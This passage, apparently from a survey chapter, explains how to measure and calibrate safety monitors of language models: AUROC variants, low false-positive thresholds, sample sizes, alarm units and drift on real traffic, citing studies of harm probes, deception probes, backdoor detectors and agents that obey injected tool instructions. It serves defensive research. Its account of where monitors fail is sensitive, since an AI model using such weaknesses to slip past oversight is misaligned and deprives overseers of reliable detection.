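Partial AUROC is the area under the curve between two FPRs, usually zero and a chosen maximum. Dividing it by the width of that range, as in the table, gives the average TPR over the range. Without this division, a perfect monitor would score 0.1 on the range from 0 to 10%, so authors need to state which version they use. Partial AUROC draws on more benign scores than the TPR at a single FPR, so it is less noisy. But it weights every FPR in the range equally, so on the range from 0 to 10%, FPRs above 1% get nine tenths of the weight. This makes it of little use to an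 operator who can tolerate an FPR of at most 0.5%.

Log-space AUROC corrects this imbalance by measuring the area on a logarithmic FPR axis. If TPR(f) is the TPR at an FPR of f, the area between FPRs a and b, scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1, is

log-space AUROC = (1 / ln(b/a)) × ∫ (TPR(f) / f) df, with f running from a to b.

In Anthropic's study of low-compute classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues use FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, with half of the weight on those below 1%. Random guessing scores about 0.02 on this metric and 0.5 on ordinary AUROC, so the two metrics' values are not directly comparable. They chose the metric because they found the TPR at a single FPR too noisy and ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs.

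The study compared ways of detecting requests for information about biological weapons. The researchers trained probes on a large model's activations, retrained only the last layers of that model, and trained separate classifiers of several sizes. By log-space AUROC, retraining a single layer did about as well as a separate classifier that needs 25% of the large model's compute. A linear probe that keeps a running average of its token scores needs almost no extra compute, and it scored between separate classifiers that need 2% and 9%. A probe that averages over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier. When the researchers used the running-average probe or the retrained layer to screen prompts for the largest classifier, total compute fell more than tenfold without a significant loss in log-space AUROC.

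These scores come from a difficult test in which many of the harmless prompts look harmful, so Cunningham and colleagues expect its FPRs to be higher than those on typical traffic. The exact amounts of compute used are confidential, and some of the published figures are only illustrative.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, report a large improvement in detection that AUROC barely reflects. Their probe gives a high score only when several stretches of a conversation look harmful, so a single technical term is not enough. On conversations about biology, it raised AUROC by less than a percentage point over a strong existing probe, which had an AUROC of 0.974, but it raised the TPR at 1% FPR by 35.55%.

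The same study tested a probe of the kind Google DeepMind developed for Gemini. On the harder of two biology test sets, it had a log-space AUROC of only 0.196 when it read activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Its average AUROC over both sets was about 0.958, so its AUROC on the harder set must have been at least 0.916. He et al. also observe that log-space AUROC closely tracks the TPR at 1% FPR. This is unsurprising, because 1% is the midpoint of their FPR range on a logarithmic axis.

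Log-space AUROC still combines results from different FPRs that an operator may need to see separately. A monitor that catches half of all harmful cases at every FPR from 0.1% to 10% scores 0.5, and so does one that catches nothing below 1% and everything from 1% upwards. If the operator's FPR limit is 0.5%, only the first monitor is useful. If the limit is 2%, the second catches twice as many harmful cases as the first.

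The FPR at a fixed TPR is the share of benign cases that would raise an alarm if the operator insisted on catching a set share of harmful ones, such as 95%. It suits a setting where a miss is unacceptable and false alarms only use computing time. This metric reverses the ranking in the table. The monitor with tightly bunched harmful scores comes out best, though it catches only 4% of harmful cases at 1% FPR. The result depends on the harmful cases that are hardest to detect. In a test with 37 harmful runs, such as the one in *AgentDecept*, a 95% target permits only one miss, so two mislabelled or unusual runs could determine the FPR.

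*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a study of how well monitors can judge a model from its chain of thought, multiplies the TPR by the true-negative rate (1 − FPR). It calls the product g-mean² and credits it to Guan and colleagues (2025). On a ROC plot, this is the area of the rectangle below and to the right of the operating point. It is high when both error rates are moderate. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% scores 0.64, while one with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 1% scores 0.59. On a million harmless runs, the higher-scoring monitor would raise 190,000 more false alarms.

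In the table, one monitor catches 4% of harmful cases at 1% FPR and another catches 61%, but both have the same best possible product. Researchers can use this metric to compare how much evidence different models' reasoning contains, but it is a poor basis for choosing a monitor that must raise few false alarms.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, where the model's output could have serious consequences, such as when it gives medical or investment advice. The probes flag situations that deserve attention, even if no misbehaviour occurs.

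The researchers had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples and removed those that a simple classifier could recognise from individual words. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six existing datasets, including medical transcripts, conversations with tool use and posts about mental health. They had used parts of four of these datasets while developing their methods, so only the other two were completely new. Half of the cases in each test set were high-stakes.

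The main probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916, but the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% FPR. Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to classify the conversations itself, caught 55% but needed about a million times as much computation as the probes. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user.

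The choice of metric also changed the ranking. The probes had a higher mean AUROC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, but the prompted model caught more at 1% FPR. A developer who needed a 1% FPR and compared only AUROCs would have chosen the weaker monitor.

The 43% detection rate may be optimistic for live traffic. GPT-4o rated how high the stakes were in each case, and the researchers discarded cases with middling ratings or low confidence. Real traffic includes these borderline cases, which are likely to cause many of the false alarms. One of the six test sets also has only 43 low-stakes conversations, so a 1% false-positive limit allows no false alarms on that set.

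McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probes as a first filter at an FPR of 20% to 40%. By the cost formula from the first section, the second monitor would then run on 20% to 40% of harmless conversations. This would save most of the second monitor's cost, but far less than one might expect from the probe's tiny cost.

McKenzie and colleagues tested combinations of a probe and a language model by sending the cases closest to the median probe score to the language model and averaging the two scores. This often raised mean AUROC for a given amount of computation. It is less suited to a low FPR, because the benign cases that cause false alarms have probe scores far above the median. The language model checks those cases only if it receives most of the traffic. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend this routing rule for deployment.

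A small amount of data from the deployment setting improved the probe considerably. A post on the project by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues reports that adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. These tests covered only the four datasets with development examples. The post claims that the probe with 256 examples outperforms all the baselines, including the prompted 70B model. The size of that lead is unclear because the paper gives the prompted model's mean AUROC as 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another.

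The post also reports these gains in AUROC, without the matching TPRs at 1% FPR. Under the equal-variance formula, AUROCs of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97 correspond to TPRs of about 33%, 45% and 63%. The measured TPR at the starting AUROC of 0.91 was 43%, higher than the formula's 33%, so the formula gives only a rough idea of the improvement. Training on examples from the target dataset also makes that data familiar to the probe, so the new score does not show how the probe would handle another kind of conversation.

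### Comparing monitors with the model's own refusals

A language model that refuses harmful requests acts as a detector. Its TPR is the share of harmful prompts it refuses, and its FPR is the share of benign prompts it refuses. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) asked whether monitors that read a model's activations catch more harmful prompts than the model's refusals do.

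The model's refusals give a single operating point, while a monitor has one for every threshold and can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall. To make the comparison fair, Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flags exactly as many benign prompts as the model refuses. Whichever catches more harmful prompts is then the better detector at that false-positive rate.

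The study also shows what can happen without this matching. Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts, of which the typical model refuses about 1%, and then applied them to reworded prompts. One probe flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, while the typical model refused only 4.5% of them. The probe also flagged 72% and 79% of two groups of harmful prompts that the model had answered, but some of this apparent improvement on refusals may come from the probe's higher false-positive rate.

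The main test used 15 open models and 2,248 prompts, reworded so that harmful requests looked more innocent and harmless ones more suspicious. The table gives the median across the models for the refusals and for several detectors at the matched false-positive rate.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | n/a | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of the user's instruction | 0.62 | 22.5% |
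| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of the instruction | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Small neural-network probe, end of the instruction | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard is a monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for known harmful and harmless prompts. Its results depend strongly on the position at which it reads the activations. At the end of the user's instruction, it caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did in 13 of the 15 models. Just before the reply, it caught more in 12 models and fewer in none. The two probes and Llama Guard 3, Meta's separately trained guard model, have almost the same AUROC, but the share of harmful prompts they catch at this low FPR ranges from 31.5% to 39.5%.

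Mishra and colleagues also work out where a monitor's gain over refusals comes from. If the model refuses a share r of harmful prompts, and the monitor flags a share p of those refused and a share q of those answered, then

gain = (1 − r) × q − r × (1 − p).

For Latent Guard just before the reply, the medians are r = 0.32, p = 0.94 and q = 0.18. Flagging answered prompts adds about 12 percentage points and missing refused ones subtracts about 2, for a net gain of about 10. The measured median gain is 7.4 points. The two figures differ because each median is taken separately over 15 models, and combining separate medians need not give the median gain.

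Much of this gain may come from the way the researchers counted refusals. They looked for phrases from a fixed list, so a refusal worded differently counted as an answer. In a check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals without a listed phrase. Further tests showed that the activations just before the reply largely reflect the model's decision to refuse. A monitor that reads these activations is a sensitive measure of that decision, but it cannot reliably catch harmful requests that the model has no tendency to refuse.

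Matching false-positive rates makes the comparison fair within each model but not between models. Llama-3-8B refused 15.5% of benign prompts and Qwen2.5-14B only 1.3%, so the false-positive rate allowed for Latent Guard was about twelve times as high on Llama-3-8B. Latent Guard, reading just before the reply, caught 61% of harmful prompts on Llama-3-8B and 32% on Qwen2.5-14B.

The result also depends on which benign prompts researchers use to set the threshold. Some in this test were ordinary requests with alarming words, such as "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination." The linear probe's training data had included similar harmless requests. When Mishra and colleagues set the probe's threshold to match the false-positive rate of the models' refusals on these prompts alone, the probe's detection rate was 47 percentage points higher than that of the refusals. At that threshold,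 however, the probe flagged 59% of another group of harmless prompts, written in the style of attempts to get around a model's safety training, while the models typically refused 4% of them. When the researchers matched false-positive rates on that group instead, the probe's detection rate was 8 points lower than that of the refusals. Even with all 536 benign prompts together, the threshold for a typical model depends on only about 24 false positives.

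## How to set a threshold: sample size and the unit of alarm

Live traffic arrives without labels, so an operator cannot plot its ROC curve and has to choose the threshold beforehand, on other data. How closely the false-positive rate on live traffic matches the budgeted rate depends on how many benign cases the operator used to set the threshold and on what counts as one alarm.

### Calibrating on benign cases

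After training the monitor, the developer leaves it unchanged, runs it on a calibration set of benign cases not used in training, and sorts their scores from highest to lowest. With 1,000 cases and a false-alarm budget of 1%, the monitor may raise an alarm on ten of them. The threshold is therefore the eleventh-highest score, the 99th percentile of the calibration scores, and the monitor raises an alarm on any case that scores strictly above it.

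The developer then freezes the threshold and runs the monitor on test data that has influenced no earlier decision. The realised FPR is the share of benign test cases that score above the threshold. The results should include it alongside the TPR, because a high TPR means little if the realised FPR exceeds the allowed rate.

Reading the TPR at 1% FPR off a test set's own ROC curve skips the calibration step and overstates the TPR when the test set is small. For example, a monitor whose scores follow the equal-variance model with an AUROC of 0.95 has a true TPR of 50% at 1% FPR. If the test set has 100 benign cases, one may raise an alarm, so the threshold is the second-highest benign score. On average, about 2% of new benign cases score above that threshold, but the measured FPR is still 1% because the threshold was chosen to make it so. The measured TPR averages about 57%. With 10,000 benign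 test cases, the bias almost disappears. Choosing the best of several probes, layers or alarm rules by their test results adds more bias, because part of the winner's lead is probably due to chance.

### Ties

The rule "strictly above" matters when many cases share a score, as they do with guard models that return only a few distinct values. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 benign calibration cases score 1.0 and another 30 score 0.9. An alarm at 0.9 or higher would flag 3.5% of the benign cases, while an alarm strictly above 0.9 would flag 0.5%. No threshold gives exactly 1%, and the strict rule stays under that limit, but the monitor misses every harmful case that scores 0.9.

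Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *PrefixGuard*, which describes monitors that warn when an AI agent is about to fail a task. They set the threshold very slightly above a calibration score, but their code compared scores as 32-bit numbers, which are too coarse to represent such a small difference. Cases tied with the calibration score therefore also raised alarms, which inflated both the false-alarm rate and recall in several experiments.

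After the switch to 64-bit numbers, the monitors in 25 of 48 experiments raised no alarm on any test case. These monitors sort an agent's progress into a few risk states, and successful runs reached the riskiest state so often that raising an alarm there would have exceeded the 10% limit on false positives. On the benchmark where the method worked best, one version caught 83.7% of failures with a measured false-positive rate of 8.8%.

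### How many benign cases a threshold needs

Calibration scores are a sample of benign traffic, so a threshold taken from them can be too low by chance. If the threshold is the eleventh-highest of 1,000 scores, the true FPR exceeds the 1% budget in about 58% of possible calibration sets and exceeds 1.7% in 5% of them. An operator who has to stay within the budget therefore needs a safety margin.

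Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, calculate this margin from the ranks of the calibration scores. Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one kind of error below a fixed limit and makes the other as rare as possible. The calculation works for any monitor and assumes nothing about the shape of its score distribution.

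Let α be the budget and m the number of independent benign calibration cases. Let c be the score that exactly a share α of benign traffic exceeds. A threshold below c breaks the budget. If the threshold is the r-th highest calibration score, it lies below c only when fewer than r calibration cases score above c. Each case does so with probability α, so the chance of breaking the budget is the binomial sum

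P(true FPR > α) = Σ (m choose j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(m − j), with j running from 0 to r − 1.

The developer chooses the largest r for which this chance is at most δ, for example 5%. For 1,000 cases, a budget of 1% and a δ of 5%, r is 5, so only four calibration cases may score above the threshold. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent algorithm that counts ranks from the lowest score upwards. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) describes a similar rule as a modification of the ordinary quantile estimate.

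The smallest usable calibration set follows from the case r = 1, in which the threshold is the highest calibration score. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^m, which is the chance that none of the m cases scores above c. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| False-alarm budget | Benign cases for 95% confidence | Benign cases for 99% confidence |
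|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, certifying a threshold takes at least roughly 3 divided by the FPR budget in benign runs. With fewer runs, no finite threshold can be certified, and a monitor that must stay within the budget can never raise an alarm. In the first section's example, the FPR would have to be about 0.008% for half of all alarms to be real. Certifying a threshold for that budget would take about 37,000 benign runs.

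A better monitor does not reduce these numbers. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) points out that even a score that separates the two classes perfectly needs enough calibration cases to pass such a check.

Using the minimum number of calibration cases also makes the threshold strict. With 299 cases and a 1% budget, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch about 30% of harmful cases on average. It would catch about 39% with 1,000 cases, about 47% with 10,000, and 50% if the developer knew the exact score that 1% of benign traffic exceeds.

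The ordinary quantile also has a guarantee, though a weak one. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true FPR exceeds the budget by no more than √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)). The proof allows for ties if the alarm rule is strict. With m = 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the possible excess is 4.3 percentage points, so the bound is useless for a 1% budget. Reducing the excess to one point would take about 18,400 cases. The bound is loose because it holds for every possible threshold at once, whereas the binomial sum applies to a single rank.

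*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* applies the simpler minimum of 100 negatives mentioned earlier. One of its probes has an AUROC of 0.992 on a set of 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers, but the paper lists TPR at 1% FPR as "n/a" because the set has too few honest answers. This minimum is sensible but lenient, because even if none of 100 benign cases raises an alarm, the true FPR could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. Another of the paper's test sets has 371 honest answers and would meet the stricter minimum of 299.

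### Confidence intervals for small slices

The TPR has its own sampling error, which depends on the number of harmful cases in the slice. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is a standard way to express this error. Its lower end is the TPR at which the monitor would catch at least as many cases as it did only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the TPR at which the monitor would catch that many or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The table gives intervals for a monitor that catches 80% of the harmful cases in a slice.

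| Harmful cases in the slice | Caught | 95% interval for the TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% |

A slice of ten cases cannot distinguish a monitor that misses half of that behaviour family from one that catches nearly all of it. The sample-size formula applies to misses as well as false alarms, so even a monitor that misses nothing must be tested on 14 cases before its developer can be 95% confident that the TPR is at least 80%, and on 29 cases for a TPR of at least 90%.

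These intervals treat the threshold as fixed and the cases as independent. Ten rewordings of one scenario provide little more information than a single case, so the sample size should be the number of scenarios. Comparing two monitors on the same slice requires a different calculation, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. A developer can use the paired bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the slice with replacement, recomputing the difference between the two TPRs each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. This method can detect a difference even when the monitors' separate intervals overlap.

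### The unit of alarm

An FPR also depends on what the developer counts. A monitor may score every token, message or action, while the person who responds to an alarm has to deal with a whole agent run or user task. If each of n harmless steps raises an alarm with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in the run is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If false alarms are independent across steps, a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per step raises an alarm on 22.6% of harmless runs with five steps, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with twenty. Keeping the rate at 1% per ten-step run would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per step.

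Real steps are rarely independent, since an agent working on a harmless security task may look suspicious at every step. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 5% per step and each run has ten steps. If the same runs raise an alarm at every step, the rate per run is also 5%. If no run raises more than one alarm, the rate per run is 50%. A developer who knows only the rate per step cannot tell where in this range the rate per run falls, and testing more steps does not help, because the rate per step does not show how alarms cluster.

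The remedy is to choose as the unit whatever someone has to respond to, and to give each unit one score. If the unit is a run and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as any step exceeds the threshold, the run's score is the highest of its step scores. The developer then calibrates on these scores, so the sample size is the number of runs. A thousand steps from 50 runs count as 50 cases, which is too few to certify a 5% budget.

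The FPR and the TPR need the same unit, because a harmful run with many steps also gives the monitor many chances to catch it. *AgentDecept* used different units for the two and limited the FPR to 1% per turn. Its runs averaged 16 turns, so this limit allows an FPR per run of 1% to 16%, or about 15% if turns are independent.

*ConfGuard* (2026) compares the two ways of calibrating a monitor of language-model agents that plan machine maintenance, with a target false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Calibrating on short windows of a machine's data, each treated as a separate case, gave an average rate of 9.8% in tests that followed machines until they failed. Calibrating on whole histories kept every version of the monitor below 5% on both of the study's datasets.

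### A deception probe with the wrong unit

Mismatched units also inflated the main result of a study of deception probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, trained linear probes on activations and reported a TPR of at least 96% at 1% FPR. They averaged the probe's token scores over each reply, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reimplemented the method in *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study mainly about models trained to lie. They could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which pooled the tokens of all calibration samples and took the 99th percentile of the token scores. When they took the percentile over whole samples instead, the TPR on Roleplaying, a dataset in which a model plays a character with a reason to lie, fell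 from 96% to 73.2%.

The direction of the error is surprising because averages vary less than single token scores. The 99th percentile of token scores should therefore usually be higher than that of reply averages, and the probe should have caught fewer lies with it. Differences in reply length can reverse this. Suppose 97 of 100 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.2, and the other three have 5 tokens each, all scoring 0.9. The three short replies supply fewer than 0.1% of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of token scores is 0.2, and a threshold there flags 3% of the replies. A threshold set on reply averages would be 0.9. Any deceptive reply with an average between 0.2 and 0.9 would raise an alarm only at the wrong threshold of 0.2.

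This is only a possible explanation. Cooney and colleagues cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' own warning that small changes, such as the choice of layer, could greatly change recall. AUROC does not reveal such an error. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.964 for the original probe on Roleplaying, which is compatible with either TPR.

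### Locked thresholds in four settings

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, by Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud, applies the full procedure to activation probes in four settings. Gao set thresholds for false-positive budgets of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence, fixed them, then measured the realised FPR and the TPR on test data. Gao also decided beforehand that a useful monitor must catch at least 80% of cases at each budget.

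Two of the settings involve single requests. In one, the monitor looks for high-stakes inputs in data from McKenzie and colleagues. In the other, called LASR, it predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B starts to reply, whether the model will refuse a request.

The other two settings involve agents. In AgentDojo, the monitor predicts whether an agent will carry out an unauthorised instruction it has just read in a tool's output. The unit of alarm is a security case, a set of ten attempts at the same task. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent using customer-management software in a browser will fail its task. The unit of alarm is a template that covers several versions of one task.

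In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that uses only visible information, such as the text, with an activation probe and with a joint monitor that combines the two. The table shows the main results.

| Setting and monitor | Benign calibration units | AUROC | FPR and TPR at the 5% budget | FPR and TPR at the 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
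| LASR refusals, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo, probe on the last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| AgentDojo, probe on the average over all tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, probe | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

No monitor reached 80% at both budgets. Gao distinguishes three causes, each of which needs a different remedy: too little calibration data, poor separation of the scores at low FPRs, and a shift between the calibration and test data.

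ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 benign templates for calibration, fewer than the 29 that a 10% budget requires. Even a threshold set at the highest of the 23 scores can certify no budget tighter than about 12%. The locked monitor therefore never raises an alarm, and its realised FPR is zero. Gao reports that no threshold exists, because counting the zero as a success would reward a monitor for doing nothing.

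A small calibration set also affected the result for high-stakes inputs. Sixty-nine cases are barely enough for a 5% budget, so the threshold had to be the highest calibration score, and the realised FPR was only 0.7%. The TPR of 64% is therefore a better result than "64% at a 5% budget" suggests. A larger calibration set would probably have allowed a lower threshold and a higher TPR.

The LASR setting gives the clearer evidence of poor separation. With 372 calibration cases, the safety margin was small. When Gao removed the margin and used the ordinary 5% quantile, the activation probe still caught only 75% of refusals. Too many of the requests the model answers score as high as those it refuses, and more calibration data cannot change that. At the 10% budget, the ordinary quantile raised the TPR to 81%, but the realised FPR of 11.4% exceeded the budget.

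Some of the LASR test requests also appeared in the training data. When Gao repeated the analysis on the 762 that did not, the joint monitor caught 71% and 77% of refusals at the two budgets, almost the same as before.

The AgentDojo results show how a shift between calibration and test data can raise the false-positive rate. For the probe on the last token, the threshold for the 10% budget was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which guarantees an FPR of at most 8.9% at 95% confidence if the test cases come from the same source. On the test data, 14 of the 75 cases with a harmless attempt (18.7%) raised false alarms. If the two sets had the same distribution, the expected number would be about four, and the chance of 14 or more would be 0.17%. The text-based and joint monitors did slightly worse, at 20%. The calibration and test sets contained different user tasks, so adding more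 cases from the calibration tasks would not have solved the problem.

At the 5% budget, the AgentDojo monitors detected almost nothing. The probe on the last token, which Gao had named as primary, caught 2 of 38 cases, with an exact confidence interval of 0.6% to 17.8%. The probe on the average over all tokens caught none, despite its AUROC of 0.922. Comparing that AUROC with the TPR is somewhat unfair, because the AUROC is based on single attempts and the TPR on cases of ten attempts. The sample is also small enough that zero out of 38 is compatible with a true TPR of up to 9%. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, and therefore labels the test's support insufficient.

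The choice of ten attempts also affected the result. In a later analysis, Gao regrouped the same scores into smaller sets of attempts and recalibrated each time. At the 5% budget, the text-based monitor caught 36% of cases with one attempt, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. The figure for one attempt comes from only 14 cases, so its interval runs from about 13% to 65%, but the steady decline suggests that a result for repeated attempts is a poor guide to how often the monitor would catch an agent that tries once. In 31 of the 82 test cases, the ten attempts included both safe and unsafe ones. Such cases count towards both the FPR and the TPR, so these rates differ from those of a monitor that sorts whole cases into harmful and benign.

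The LASR data also include a case where AUROC fell but detection improved. Gao retrained the activation probe to maximise partial AUROC for FPRs up to 10%. Full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% FPR budget the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the realised FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results. A similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

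Access to activations helped in both single-request settings. At the 5% budget, the joint monitor caught 26 percentage points more high-stakes inputs than the text-based one (interval 15 to 43) and 11 points more refusals (interval 8 to 14). The probes contain useful information, but none of the four settings shows that they can support a reliable alarm at the chosen budget. Two settings use data whose earlier results Gao knew, and the other two test a single 7B model, so the study cannot show how often activation monitors fail in general.

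### Conformal risk control

A developer with few calibration cases can accept a weaker guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, compares two guarantees. Under the stronger one, which resembles the guarantee above, the true FPR stays within the budget for all but a share δ of possible calibration sets. The weaker one, from a method called conformal risk control, keeps the FPR within the budget only on average over calibration sets.

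If k of n benign calibration cases score above a threshold, conformal risk control accepts the threshold when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The formula treats the next case as if it were already in the calibration set and had raised a false alarm. With 1,000 cases and a 1% budget, it allows nine to score above the threshold, compared with ten for the ordinary quantile and four for the 95% guarantee. The true FPR still exceeds 1% in about 46% of calibration sets, but it is low enough in the others to keep the average within 1%. The method needs only 19 cases for a 5% budget, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. For an operator who will calibrate once and then rely on the threshold for months, the 95% guarantee is worth the extra data, because they have only one calibration set and its FPR could be above the average.

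Schirmer and colleagues count alarms per complete output. Their monitor scores an answer or conversation as it unfolds and stops at the first score beyond the threshold. A stop on a safe output counts as one false alarm. In tests on solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations, false-alarm rates stayed within the targets. The monitor flagged wrong mathematics answers about halfway through. It raised alarms earlier than a more complex method that trains a separate estimator for every step.

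Detection depended on the quality of the scores. With a classifier trained to spot harm token by token, the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset. With Llama Guard's scores on another, it caught less than 80%, even when the false-alarm target was high. The mathematics test also included a version that used the model's confidence in its own words, which avoids running a separate scoring model. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, this change reduced detection from over 90% to about 50%.

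The guarantee covers only one kind of error. A developer can instead calibrate on harmful cases to limit the share that the monitor misses, but must then accept the resulting FPR. When Schirmer and colleagues set a low limit on misses, false alarms became frequent.

Conformal risk control also assumes that calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds if all the cases are drawn independently from the same traffic. Gao notes that exchangeability is not enough for the stronger guarantee, which requires independence. Neither guarantee holds if the traffic changes, however large the calibration set. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user messages flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from a second benign source.

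## What happens to a threshold on new benign traffic

As the AgentDojo results suggested, a false-alarm budget holds only for the benign population that supplied the calibration cases.

### How a shift in scores multiplies false alarms

Suppose a monitor's scores on the harmless prompts a developer collected for calibration are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.326, so that the monitor flags 1% of these prompts. If scores on harmless prompts from real users have the same shape and spread but a mean of 1, the monitor will flag 9.2% of them. Its false-positive rate in use would then be about nine times the 1% budget it met in testing.

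The AUROC within each population can stay the same. Suppose harmful prompts in each population score 2.326 units higher on average than the harmless prompts there, with the same spread. The AUROC is then 0.95 in both populations, but the TPR at the fixed threshold rises from 50% to 84%. A developer who looked only at AUROC and TPR would think the monitor had improved.

The same shift raises the FPR by a larger factor when the budget is stricter. A 5% FPR rises to 26%, about five times the budget, and a 0.1% FPR rises to 1.8%, about eighteen times the budget. A wider spread of scores also raises the FPR. If real users' scores kept the mean of 0 but had a standard deviation of 1.5, a threshold set for a 1% FPR would give 6%.

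*SpecGuard* (2026) gives real histograms of this kind for a detector of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detector's score measures agreement about the next token, and a low score is suspicious. Harmless structured tasks score high, while harmless summaries score lower and vary more. Cases with the trigger still average far below harmless ones in all four test domains, and even on summaries the AUROC is 0.874. But because harmless scores differ between domains, a threshold set in one domain can be badly wrong in another.

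### Thresholds from curated prompts on real traffic

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how far thresholds drift between curated prompts and those of real chatbot users. It tested four monitors that use a model's internals and one that reads only the text, on four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from twelve families of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training.

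For each monitor and model, the researchers set a threshold that gave a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then counted false alarms on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Monitor | What it scores | FPR on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | How near the prompt lies to benign and harmful reference prompts, layer by layer | 11.6% to 27.2% |
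| GradSafe | How training on the prompt would change the model's weights, compared with safe and unsafe examples | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| Linear probe | Activations at one layer | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| HiddenDetect | Signs of refusal in the activations | 2.6% to 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | How improbable a language model finds the text | 12.2% to 17.4% |

On Dolly prompts outside the calibration set, MTK's FPR on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%, so testing only on curated data would not have revealed the problem. On WildChat, a second set of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of monitor and model exceeded the 5% budget, much the same result as on ToxicChat.

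Chance could explain some of the excess, because the 5% threshold was set on only 200 calibration prompts and the FPR was measured on only 500 test prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the two sets were exchangeable, the measured FPR would exceed about 9% only one time in twenty. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations are above that bound, and most remain above it after a correction for the number of comparisons.

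The Dolly set was also smaller than the ToxicChat calibration set, which had about 1,000 prompts. To check whether its size caused the higher FPR, the researchers recalibrated MTK on random ToxicChat subsets as small as the Dolly set. The FPR on new ToxicChat prompts was still lower than with the Dolly threshold. The source of the calibration prompts therefore matters here, and their number does not explain the gap.

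The threshold ends up too low partly because MTK and the linear probe use other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text, which gives new Dolly prompts unusually low scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, since windowed perplexity has no reference examples and also exceeded its allowed false-positive rate on all four models. A developer who calibrates on held-out prompts from the training source should still expect the threshold to flag too many benign prompts from other sources.

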